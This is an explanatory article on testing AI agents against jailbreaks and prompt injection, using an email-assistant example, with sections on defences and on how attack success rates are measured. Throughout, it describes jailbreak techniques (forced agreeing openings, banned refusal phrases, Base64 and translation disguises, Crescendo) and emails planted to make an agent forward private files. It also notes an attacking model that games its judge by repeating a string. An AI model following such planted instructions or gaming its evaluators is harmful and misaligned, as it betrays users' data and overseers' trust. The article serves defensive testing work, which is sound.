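Suppose somebody uses a model with no system prompt and talks it into writing an explicit story that it would normally refuse. The user wanted the story and keeps it private. This is a jailbreak because it breaks only the model developer's rules. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, from maxime.sh, quotes Willison's definition of prompt injection, which does not cover this case because it requires an application to join trusted text to untrusted text. The Japan AI Safety Institute would probably call it direct prompt injection, since it uses that term for any malicious prompt that an attacker enters directly. If a company's system prompt also forbade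 explicit stories, the same request would be both a jailbreak and prompt injection under Willison's definition.

Suppose an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One message, from a stranger, tells the assistant to find some private files and forward them to an outside address, and the assistant does so. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the stranger overrides the employee's request without logging in, and the employee is harmed. The attack does not require a jailbreak, because forwarding a file is an ordinary task that the model has no reason to refuse.

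A supplier's good results on jailbreak tests are therefore weak evidence that a company's email assistant resists prompt injection. The two attacks can also occur together, because a planted email may contain a jailbreak if the attacker wants the model to do something it would otherwise refuse.

### Why a model follows a stranger's text

Developers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that a database never runs a visitor's input as a command. David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that nothing similar exists for language models. A model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and has no separate category for data.

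David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", which in security means a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but in his view it will always be possible to confuse a language model, so developers should limit what can happen when someone does.

Applications tag each part of the input to show whether it comes from the system, the user or the model itself. According to Willison (2026), Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models also judge the source by the style of the text, which suggests one reason they confuse sources. Willison reports that when the researchers reworded the injected text to look less like the model's privileged text, the average success rate of their attacks fell from 61 to 10 percent, although a human reader would hardly notice the change.

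If testers plant an instruction in one style and the model ignores it, they have tested only that style. The same instruction might work if it looked like an entry in the system's own notes.

### Two families of direct attack

The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts direct attacks into those that give instructions competing with the safeguards and those that put the request into a form the safeguards do not recognise.

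Competing instructions work because a model learns in training both to follow requests and to refuse some of them. An attacker can tell the model to start its answer by agreeing, which makes a refusal less likely because each new word depends on the words before it. The attacker can also forbid the usual phrases of refusal, or ask the model to play a character who has no rules about what to refuse. NIST also describes attacks on style. Refusals usually sound professional, so a demand for very simple or casual language makes them less likely.

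Attacks written in unfamiliar forms can succeed because safety training covers a narrower range of text than the rest of a model's training. The model may have learned to read Morse code, Pig Latin or Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) but learned to refuse harmful requests only in plain language. Attackers can also swap a sensitive word for a synonym, split it into pieces or translate the request into a less common language. These disguises also get past filters that search for forbidden words. If the model accepts images, a forbidden word in a picture may get past a text filter.

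The audit request in the institute's sample exercise combined both families of attack. The official pretext competed with the chatbot's rules, and encoding the answer hid it from the output filter.

Knowing which family an attack belongs to helps developers choose a fix. If an attack hides text in Base64, they can decode it before the filter checks it. It is harder to stop competing instructions from swaying a model, because the model has to follow instructions to be useful.

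An attack can also take several messages. In the Crescendo attack, which NIST describes, the attacker starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the real request. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a software security non-profit, recommends separate tests for single messages and longer conversations, because a rule that works on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

Indirect attackers can use all of these techniques, and they can also hide the instruction from people. NIST describes instructions placed in parts of a page that readers cannot see, and short instructions that send the model to another page containing more. An injected email could also instruct an assistant to send copies of the email to everyone in the user's address book, which would let the attack spread like a computer worm.

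### Working backwards from the harm

Testers need to know every channel through which text reaches the model. OWASP lists user input, retrieved documents, tool results and messages from other agents. For the company chatbot, the list would include the chat window, the document store and the support tickets it can look up. If customers can write tickets, an outsider can get text into a chatbot that only employees can log in to.

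The testers then choose a harmful result to try to cause. NIST groups the aims of indirect attacks into three kinds: breaking the service, for example by making the model do a long task before every answer; producing wrong output, such as a false summary or a recommendation for a fraudulent product; and obtaining private data. Testers and the people who design defences tend to concentrate on stolen data and unauthorised actions. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 published defences and found none that protected a system's availability.

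The Japan AI Safety Institute has the planner work backwards from the result. The planner decides what the model would have to output to cause the harm, then what input would produce that output. Suppose the harmful result is that a customer's contract terms reach a competitor by email. For this to happen:

- the email tool must accept an outside address;
- the model must ask the tool to send a message containing the terms;
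- the contract must be in the text the model has read, or the model must be able to search for it;
- the page with the planted instruction must come up when an employee asks an ordinary question.

If the email tool rejects outside addresses, testers know before writing any prompts that this route is closed. They can look for another, such as a support ticket that the customer can read.

OWASP suggests testing the search separately from the model. Testers add a document to the store by the normal route, check that a realistic question retrieves it, and then see whether the model follows its instructions. Otherwise, they may credit the model with resisting an attack that failed because the search never found the document. They should also try documents that match the question poorly, since search systems sometimes return unexpected passages.

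Finally, the testers check the effect on the whole system. A tester who reads only the chat may see a normal summary and miss that the system has emailed out the stolen contract.

OWASP recommends pairing each attack with an automatic check for success. In one of its examples, the attack asks for a man's phone number and the check looks for any series of digits. That check would wrongly count a date or a ticket number as a success, and it would miss a phone number written out in words. Planting an invented number in the test data and searching for it in several forms would work better.

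### The three stages

The Japan AI Safety Institute divides the attack itself into three stages. Many attack scenarios need the same first step, such as getting the model to ignore its system prompt, and the division saves testers from having to rediscover that step for every scenario.

In the first stage, testers try a wide range of known single-prompt attacks, regardless of what the system is for. They take these from research papers, blogs and the databases that come with testing tools. They want to find out which techniques work on the model. For example, role-play may fail every time, while telling the model to begin its answer with particular words succeeds. Although this stage focuses on single prompts, the institute also includes attacks that take several turns.

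In the second stage, the testers turn the techniques that worked into attacks on this system. For the chatbot, they might combine a successful opening with a request for a real document in the store and a tool request in the format the application uses. They write down the steps so that someone else can repeat them. Some steps, such as adding a contaminated document to the knowledge base, do not involve prompts.

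In the third stage, testers run the procedures against the complete system to see whether the harm occurs. They start with the prepared inputs, then adjust the wording after each reply and follow up on anything unexpected, as they did in the sample exercise.

OWASP advises testers to attack the application rather than the model directly, so that the test includes the filters. The institute's first stage can leave the filters out, as its sample exercise did. Testing the model alone shows what would happen if an attacker got past the filters, while testing the application shows how much protection the filters add. A company that can run only one of these tests should probably test the application, because that is what an attacker will face.

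### Scanners, people and attacking agents

The Japan AI Safety Institute's list of tools includes garak, from the chip maker NVIDIA, and PyRIT, from Microsoft, both of which are open source. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026) presents garak as a way for a team that has just built an internal chatbot to run a first test on hardware it already owns. This makes a scanner an easy place to start, but the institute, which compares three methods, treats scanning as preparation for testing by people.

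| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner with stored attacks | Tries many known attacks quickly and repeats them exactly | Cannot go beyond its list or adapt to the particular system |
| Human tester | Reacts to each reply, as a real attacker would | Depends on the tester's knowledge and skill |
| Attacking AI agent | Writes its own attacks towards a stated goal, and may find routes that experts missed | Needs careful instructions and a good deal of tuning |

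The institute warns that scanners report many false positives, which are failed attacks counted as successful. This can easily happen if a scanner looks for certain words in the reply. A reply may repeat a forbidden phrase as part of a refusal, or begin by agreeing to help and then contain nothing useful.

Even a fairly accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms, because most attacks fail. Suppose 50 of 10,000 stored attacks work. The scanner detects 45 of them, but also flags about 100 of the 9,950 failures, or 1 percent. More than two thirds of its 145 reported successes are wrong. The institute therefore has experts check each candidate by hand before they build on it.

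Checking the reported successes won't find the five that the scanner missed. An answer in Base64, for example, might not contain any of the words the scanner looks for. Testers can read a random sample of the reported failures to estimate how many were real successes.

The judge model that guides an attacking agent can also make mistakes and mislead the attacker. NIST notes that testers who can only send queries to the target can still use the judge's verdicts as a reward to train a model to write better attacks. *PISmith* (2026) applies this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, to attacks on prompt injection defences. If the judge rewards replies that merely sound compliant, the attacker will learn to elicit those. A check on something outside the conversation, such as whether a message arrived in a mailbox, is much harder to fool.

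### A test on an email agent

Suppose a company gives its employees an agent that reads their mail, searches their files and sends messages for them. The testers want to know whether a stranger can use the agent to steal a file.

Developers create a test employee with a realistic inbox and a file of invented salary figures. The file also contains a marker, a random string of characters that occurs nowhere else. The attack succeeds if the marker reaches a mailbox that stands in for the attacker's. The test mail server keeps every message instead of sending it out, so nothing leaves the company even if the attack works.

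The testers then write an email that looks like an ordinary enquiry from a supplier. They plant an instruction in it, addressed to the assistant rather than the employee, to find the salary file and send its contents to the outside address. They send the email from an outside account instead of pasting it into the model's input. OWASP recommends this because the text then passes through the same filters and conversions as a real attacker's would. A spam filter might stop the message, or the mail software might remove text hidden in white on a white background.

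The test employee asks for a summary of the day's messages and says nothing about files. The testers repeat the test a set number of times, chosen beforehand, then vary the wording, style and position of the instruction. They should include long instructions as well as short ones, because *Twin Agent* (2026) observes that successful attacks on the strongest current models seem to require fairly long injected text.

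An attack's chance of success also depends on how the agent finds its mail. LLMail-Inject, a public challenge run by Microsoft, invited people to attack an email assistant in four set-ups. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, later replayed 22,899 of the attacks on an agent with a newer model, gpt-5-mini. About 1.5 percent worked when the agent summarised two emails, compared with 7 percent when it used RAG to search ten. A team that tested only the two-email set-up would have underestimated the agent's risk.

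For each run, the testers keep the original email, the model version, the system prompt and the settings. They also need logs that show how far the attack got.

| How far the attack got | Where it shows | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The planted text reached the model | The full input that the application sent to the model | The filter, or the way the application marks outside text |
| The model asked to open the file or send the message | The model's output, with every tool request | The model's training, or its access to files while it reads outside mail |
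| The application carried out the request | The tool and permission logs | The limits on who may receive what |
| The marker arrived | The captured mailbox | The checks on outgoing mail |

Logs should also include failed tool requests. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, so a series of failed requests may be a company's earliest warning. Testers should note whether anyone responded to these failures.

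The agent passes if, in every planned run, the marker stays out of the outside mailbox and the application sends nothing the employee did not ask for. If the model tries to send the file but the application blocks it, the agent still passes, but testers should report that only one defence held. OWASP's general rule is more lenient, since it lets a company accept a successful attack if an alert goes off and somebody can respond in time. That may be reasonable for an offensive reply, but an email arrives in seconds and the company cannot take it back. OWASP also warns against dismissing a very harmful result just because it is rare.

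### Checking that the agent still works

An agent that never sends anything would pass this test, so the testers also give it normal work, which OWASP calls positive testing. The agent should correctly summarise an inbox with no planted message, and it should send the salary file to a colleague when the employee asks. The testers should run this second task before the attacks, because if the email tool is broken, every attack will fail even if the agent tries to follow the planted instructions.

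Some of the normal messages should resemble attacks. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes NotInject, a test set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. For the email agent, developers could use a newsletter about prompt injection. They could also use an email in which a colleague lists three things to do before a meeting, followed by a request from the employee that the agent do them. A defence that ignores all instructions in emails would stop the agent from doing what the employee asked.

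The testers should also check what happens to the employee's summary during an attack. If the agent detects the planted instruction and refuses to process any of the inbox, the files are safe, but any stranger can disable the agent by sending it an email.

### What to do about a successful attack

A developer can respond with a filter, with a clearer separation of instructions from data, or with fewer permissions for the agent.

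The simplest filters block a list of known phrases. David C advises against relying on them because attackers can keep rewording an attack. Newer filters, such as Meta's PromptGuard, are models trained to recognise injections. *PISmith* also describes filters that remove only the suspicious part of a document and let the rest through. NIST cautions that attackers can target the detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. To test a filter, developers can send it reworded and encoded versions of attacks it already blocks, along with the harmless messages described above.

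Separation means helping the model tell its instructions apart from the material it works on. The application can put markers around outside text, and can change the markers each time so that an attacker cannot imitate them. These methods make an attack less likely to work, as does training a model to prioritise some sources of instructions, but they all still depend on the model not to follow instructions in the outside text.

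Evidence on how much these defences help is mixed. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on an agent that used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Markers and paraphrasing left the agent about as useful as before but hardly improved its security. According to Cheng and Tsao's summary of the original LLMail-Inject challenge, about 15 percent of attacks succeeded against a system that marked outside text, compared with 30 to 60 percent against systems with no defence. The comparison is rough because the undefended figure covers two models and the defended figure covers only one. Even so, a 15 percent success rate is far too high for an agent that can send files to strangers.

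The application enforces permissions with ordinary code, so if an agent has no tool for sending mail, no wording will make it send any. David C recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should not be able to search a company's files, because the company would not let the stranger search them.

Under Willison's simple test, a system is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The email agent meets all three conditions. The company could make it safer by removing any one of them. Limiting outside communication is probably the easiest, since the agent could still write to colleagues but not to new outside addresses. Willison adds that the test covers only data theft, so an agent that passes it because it cannot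 contact anyone outside could still delete the employee's files.

### Which defences limit the damage

Cheng and Tsao measured the effect of splitting an email agent into a reader and an actor. The reader opens and summarizes the messages but has no tool for sending mail, while the actor can send mail but receives only the summary. The researchers also tried having the reader write the summary in fixed fields, such as sender, subject and action items, to strip out the attacker's persuasive wording. They tested each measure on the 649 attacks that had worked against the undivided agent.

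| Defence | Successful attacks out of 649 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields only | 92 | 14.18% |
| Split agent only | 2 | 0.31% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

The split made much more difference than the format. In the test where attackers tried to steal a budget figure, 28 percent of the attacks got past the fixed fields, while the split stopped all of them.

These figures probably overstate how well both defences work. The researchers chose the 649 attacks because they had worked once, but a model's behaviour varies, so some might have failed the second time without any defence. This does not explain the gap between the two defences, which faced the same attacks. A more serious problem is that the attacks were written for a single agent. Cheng and Tsao acknowledge that nobody tried to write an instruction that would survive the summary and get the actor to follow it. With both defences in place,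 injected content still got into 63.7 percent of the summaries. It did no harm in this test, but a determined attacker might be able to exploit it. *CARI* (2026) notes more generally that defences which stop a fixed set of attacks may still fail against attacks adapted to them.

Wang and colleagues showed that limits on tools also leave a gap. The strictest defences they tested nearly always stopped attacks that made the agent use an unauthorised tool, but did little against attacks that changed how it used an authorised one. For example, an employee may ask an agent to pay the invoice in the latest email, and the attacker's text may lead it to copy the wrong account number. Because the employee authorised a payment, a check on which tools the agent may use would not catch the error. False information can also lead an agent to choose the wrong branch of an "if" instruction, or to pick the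 most expensive offer when the employee asked for the cheapest.

The stricter defences also made the agent less useful. With Progent, which restricts what an agent may do with its tools, the agent completed fewer than 30 percent of its normal tasks. Task Shield, which checks each action against the user's request, made the agent take about three times as long. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed could not handle tasks in which the agent has to decide what to do next from something it reads. GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models, so these percentages may not apply to a new agent. The gap in the permission check would remain however good the model is, because the check does not examine the account number.

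More elaborate designs are meant to close this gap. In CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, one part of the system plans the actions from the user's request alone. FIDES labels information by its source and blocks sensitive actions that depend on untrusted sources. Such a rule could stop the payment, because the account number came from an email. It would also stop payment of a legitimate invoice sent by email, so somebody would have to confirm the number.

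For the company's email agent, the 2025 and 2026 evidence favours restricting permissions first, then adding filters and markers so that fewer attacks reach those limits. The agent could read outside mail without access to other files, and ask the employee to confirm before it sends anything to a new address or makes a payment. The confirmation should show the recipient and the content, since an employee who sees only "Send message?" cannot spot a wrong account number.

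Developers can test these limits more thoroughly than they can test the model. OWASP recommends sending forbidden tool requests to the permission check without involving the model. A check that refuses to send a file to an unknown address should refuse every time, and any failure is an ordinary bug that a programmer can fix. OWASP also points out that a rule written only in the system prompt will fail this test because no code enforces it.

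The employee who confirms each message needs testing too. OWASP suggests trying urgent or confusing requests, and sending so many that people start approving them without reading. If the fortieth request of the day contains the marker and the test employee approves it, the company should require confirmation only for actions that could do real harm.

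## What attack success rates show

An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attacks, but testers differ in what they count as an attack. Suppose ten testers each make 100 attempts against the email agent from the previous section, spread over four harmful tasks. Twenty attempts succeed, all by three testers and on two of the tasks. The success rate is 2 percent if counted by attempt, 50 percent if counted by task, and 30 percent if counted by tester. The rate per attempt reflects how much work an attack takes, the rate per task reflects how many kinds of harm are possible, and the rate per tester reflects how much skill matters.

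### Attempts, sessions and tasks

The choice of unit made a large difference to attack success rates in a public contest that the security firm Gray Swan AI held in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored the contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models. In 44 simulated deployments, contestants tried to make the agents leak private data, adopt forbidden goals, produce banned content or take banned actions.

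Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, which is about 3.4 percent. The organisers report an overall rate of 12.7 percent because they divided by user sessions instead of attempts. The rate by target behaviour was 100 percent, since contestants elicited every behaviour from every model at least once. A company selling one of these agents could truthfully quote the lowest figure, and a critic the highest.

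The success rate also depends on the mix of attacks. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7 percent of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1 percent. For banned actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 percent. Contestants chose where to use each kind, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, a red team that mostly types into the chat window will probably report a lower rate than one that plants documents.

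### How repeated tries add up

If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, it fails with a chance of 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with a chance of (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 2 percent chance per attempt, this grows as follows.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
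| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |
| 200 | 98% |

An attack success rate means little without the number of tries behind it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a study that compared two jailbreak methods on the same model and reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent. Its researchers had sampled 392 replies per request for the method that scored 89 percent, and only one for the other. A request with a 1 percent chance of getting a harmful reply on each try would get at least one in 392 tries 98 percent of the time.

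Chouldechova and colleagues then tested requests without a jailbreak. They sent each of 160 requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, with the randomness of its replies turned up. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one reply was judged a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88 percent on this model. The two figures come from different judges, so the comparison is rough, but repeated attempts may explain much of the success that seems to come from clever jailbreaks.

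### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula often gives the wrong answer for real systems. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports tests of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate rose from 57 percent on one try to 80 percent after 25.

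Two later Claude models show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat reported test results for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

| Test | One try | Later tries | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
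| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The most likely reason is that an average hides differences between tasks. Suppose an attack has a 4 percent chance of success per try on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, for an average of 2 percent. If every task had a 2 percent chance, the attacker would succeed on about 87 percent of them after 100 tries. Here the attacker succeeds on only about 49 percent, because more tries don't help on tasks where the attack cannot work.

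An attacker who reads each reply can improve the next attempt, so the hundredth may be much more likely to work than the first. But the company may notice the failed attempts and lock the attacker out. Testers can avoid guessing at these effects by measuring the success rate over as many tries as a real attacker would get.

### What the judge counts

Somebody, or some program, has to decide whether each attack worked. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. On average, the reported rate is then:

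reported rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on each, but it misses more successful attacks on the first system and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second, so the reported rates are 46 and 60 percent. A buyer relying on the reported rates would pick the first system even though the true rates are equal.

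As with the scanner in the previous section, false alarms matter most when real successes are rare. If *a* is zero, the reported rate is *f*.

An attacking model can also learn to exploit the judge. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes one that raised its score by repeating a string many times, because a language model tends to continue a repetition. It had found no real weakness in the defence, so the researchers checked their attacks by hand.

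*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of three Claude models, used a panel of five AI judges to re-examine every apparent success, and at least four had to agree that it was real. This check would not have found successes that the first judge missed. In the Gray Swan contest, an AI judge ruled first and human experts heard appeals. Some false successes probably still counted, because contestants had no reason to appeal when the judge wrongly ruled in their favor.

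An attack success rate can mislead if harm is poorly defined, even when a perfect judge scores the responses. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten test requests that another team had written to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the rules, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. The other team had reported a success rate of over 80 percent on these requests for GPT-4. That may only mean that the model answered reasonable questions, rather than that it is dangerous.

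### When every attack fails

Suppose the testers make 60 attempts on the email agent and none succeeds. The measured rate is zero, but if the true rate were 5 percent, 60 independent attempts would still all fail about 5 percent of the time. By the rule of three, if all *n* attempts fail, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

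To get this limit down to 1 percent, testers need 300 failed attacks in a row. They need far more if the attacker can keep trying. If an attacker has 100 independent tries, the success rate per try must be about 0.05 percent or lower to keep the chance of even one success below 5 percent. Testers would need nearly 6,000 failures in a row to support a claim that the rate is that low.

The rule also assumes that the test attempts are a random sample of the attacks the system will face. Testers who send the same email sixty times can establish that it rarely works, but they learn very little about other emails. More repetition doesn't fix this, so the choice of attacks usually matters more than the number of attempts.

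### Old attacks and new ones

CAISI's tests show how much the choice of attacks can matter. The best attack included with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces for testing agents, succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11 percent of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and its British counterpart then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in one workplace, and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other simulated workplaces.

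Both tests used the same model. A company that ran only the older attacks would have reported, in good faith, an attack success rate of 11 percent for an agent that a few skilled people could usually hijack.

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing with a fixed list of attacks or a general attack program that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. In each round, the attacker proposed some text, scored the result, kept the best attempts and revised them. They used trained attacking models, a search program that rewrote promising attacks, and people. For one defence, they also used the model's internals to compute changes to the attack. Against most of the defences, the adapted attacks succeeded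 more than 90 percent of the time.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the text so that the model can tell them apart | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist example attacks | 96% |
| PromptGuard, Protect AI and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to screen text | Above 90% |
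| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to screen text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request, to see whether it calls the same tools | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded at rates as low as 1 percent against the two defences that rearrange the prompt, and 2 percent against MetaSecAlign.

The attackers in these tests had plenty of computing power and could query the defended system repeatedly. Against the detectors, they even received the detector's confidence score after each try. A stranger who emails an agent usually gets much less feedback, so the figures are not forecasts for a real company. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences, not what resources that would take. But the figures do show that the earlier near-zero rates came from weak attacks and were therefore poor evidence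 for the defences.

People did better than the search program. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset that the search program also attempted, the program succeeded 69 percent of the time and the contestants collectively 100 percent. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but real attackers don't have to compete on equal terms either.

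Adaptive attacks still work better than fixed ones against newer models. In the jailbreak study of Claude models, fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked any more, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies.

### A large collection may contain few attacks

Developers also use successful attacks to train a model to resist them. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a red team should therefore collect as many as possible, using two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. They ran both against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 tasks, trained a copy of the model on each attacker's collection, and tried three unfamiliar attacks on the copies.

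| | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken at least once | 33.39% | 68.75% |
| Successful attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 |
| Success rate of the best unfamiliar attack after training | 27.5% | 47.5% |

PISmith supplied more attacks but produced the weaker defence. He and colleagues suspect that both programs kept reusing a few tricks, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both programs encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in wording. The RL-Hammer paper had already noted that the program could satisfy its variety check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

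To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They then measured how well these strategies explained a separate set of attacks. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off early at about 0.2 out of 1 on Qwen3-4B, while PISmith's stayed flat or drifted down. The researchers' own program, which is rewarded for successful attacks that use new strategies, reached about 0.6. A language model both described the attacks and graded the explanations, so the scores have the weaknesses of any AI judge.

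Help Net Security reported the study in November 2026 under a headline about finding the same prompt injection thousands of times. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the final test had only 40 tasks, so the main result is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The researchers had also picked tasks on which simple attacks already worked against the untrained model. PISmith's collection produced the less effective defence in three of four set-ups with different models and training methods. But outside the main comparison, the gaps were one or two tasks, and one favoured PISmith.

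The study still gives a good reason to distrust a large count of successful attacks. A company that reports 7,000 successful attacks should also say how many different strategies those attacks used.

### Injection results in 2026 system cards

AI companies publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The 2026 cards show progress, but their figures are hard to compare.

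| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface with safeguards, by the 200th attempt | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding with safeguards, one attempt by an adaptive attacker | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
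| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's indirect attacks, per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | OpenAI's indirect attacks, per query | 0.21% |

VentureBeat reported the coding result for Opus 4.8, along with an attack success rate of 7.03 percent without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the Gray Swan and browsing results. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

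Zero successful attacks in 129 web browsing scenarios is impressive, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent. The evidence is stronger if testers made many attempts in each scenario, and weaker if real websites differ from the test ones. No attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6 in one setting, but attackers eventually succeeded in most of the tests in another, so developers should look for results from a setting like their own.

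OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 0.21 percent for GPT-6 Astra, an eighteenfold improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models do so well on them. But the 0.21 percent rate is an average per query. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 19 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88 percent chance in 1,000. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a real breach.

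OpenAI also trains its models on attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and uses GPT-Red in its internal injection tests. OpenAI says this training made GPT-5.6 highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. But a model may resist an attacker it has trained against better than an unfamiliar one, so outside contests are a valuable check. In a later Gray Swan contest, described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants successfully attacked every model at least once, and some models far more often than others.

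### "Our red team failed, so the system is safe"

A company that has just paid for a red team may be tempted by this argument. It depends on at least five premises.

1. *The testers attacked as well as a real attacker would.* This premise usually fails if they used a fixed list, as the jump from 11 to 81 percent in CAISI's tests shows. It is more plausible if skilled people knew the defences and had time to adapt, but somebody may still think of an attack that they missed.
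2. *They tried as often as real attackers will.* This may hold for an internal tool with few users and a limit on queries. It fails for a popular public system, where attackers can easily make more attempts in a day than the testers made in a month.
3. *They would have noticed a success.* A company can make this premise true for some harms, for example by looking for a marker in a mailbox. It is doubtful for harms such as a false answer that looks like any other.
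4. *The system they tested is the one people use.* This holds only until the next change to the system, and it never held if the test copy lacked the real documents.
5. *They tried every route to harm.* This premise fails for almost any red team. In particular, sending inputs is a poor way to find poisoned training data.

A failed attack shows only that one input did not work on one version of the system, under the test conditions, on that occasion. Repeated failures put an upper limit on how often similar attacks are likely to work. If the same team succeeded before a repair and cannot succeed afterwards, that is good evidence that the repair helped.

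Nasr and colleagues point out that when a test finds no successful attack, it has only failed to prove that the defence is broken. One stolen file, however, is enough to prove that theft is possible, without any statistics. Developers who need a firmer guarantee have to design the system to limit what the agent can do.

### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre is a display of protection that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. Michael Feffer and colleagues applied the phrase to AI red teaming in their 2024 paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They reviewed published exercises and research, and found little agreement on the purpose of red teaming, what to test, who should do the testing and with what resources, or what to do with the results. They accepted that red teaming could be useful, but thought that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close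 to theatre.

If a company announces that its red team made thousands of attacks and almost none worked, readers can't tell from that alone whether the test was serious. The announcement could be true even if the attacks were old, the judge scoring them was poor and most of them used the same trick.

Red teaming is usually defended as a way to find faults, not to prove that there are none. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof", which needs no success rate. For example, CAISI's testers added new malicious tasks to AgentDojo and often got the agent to run a program from an untrusted address, send off a user's files or email phishing links to everyone the user was due to meet. A developer who learns this before release can remove a tool or add a confirmation step.

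The reply is a good defence of red teaming, but it doesn't justify a press release that treats a low attack success rate as proof of safety. Whether a red-teaming exercise is more than a show probably depends less on the quality of the attacks than on whether anyone has the power to delay the release or pay for repairs.

### What makes a figure usable

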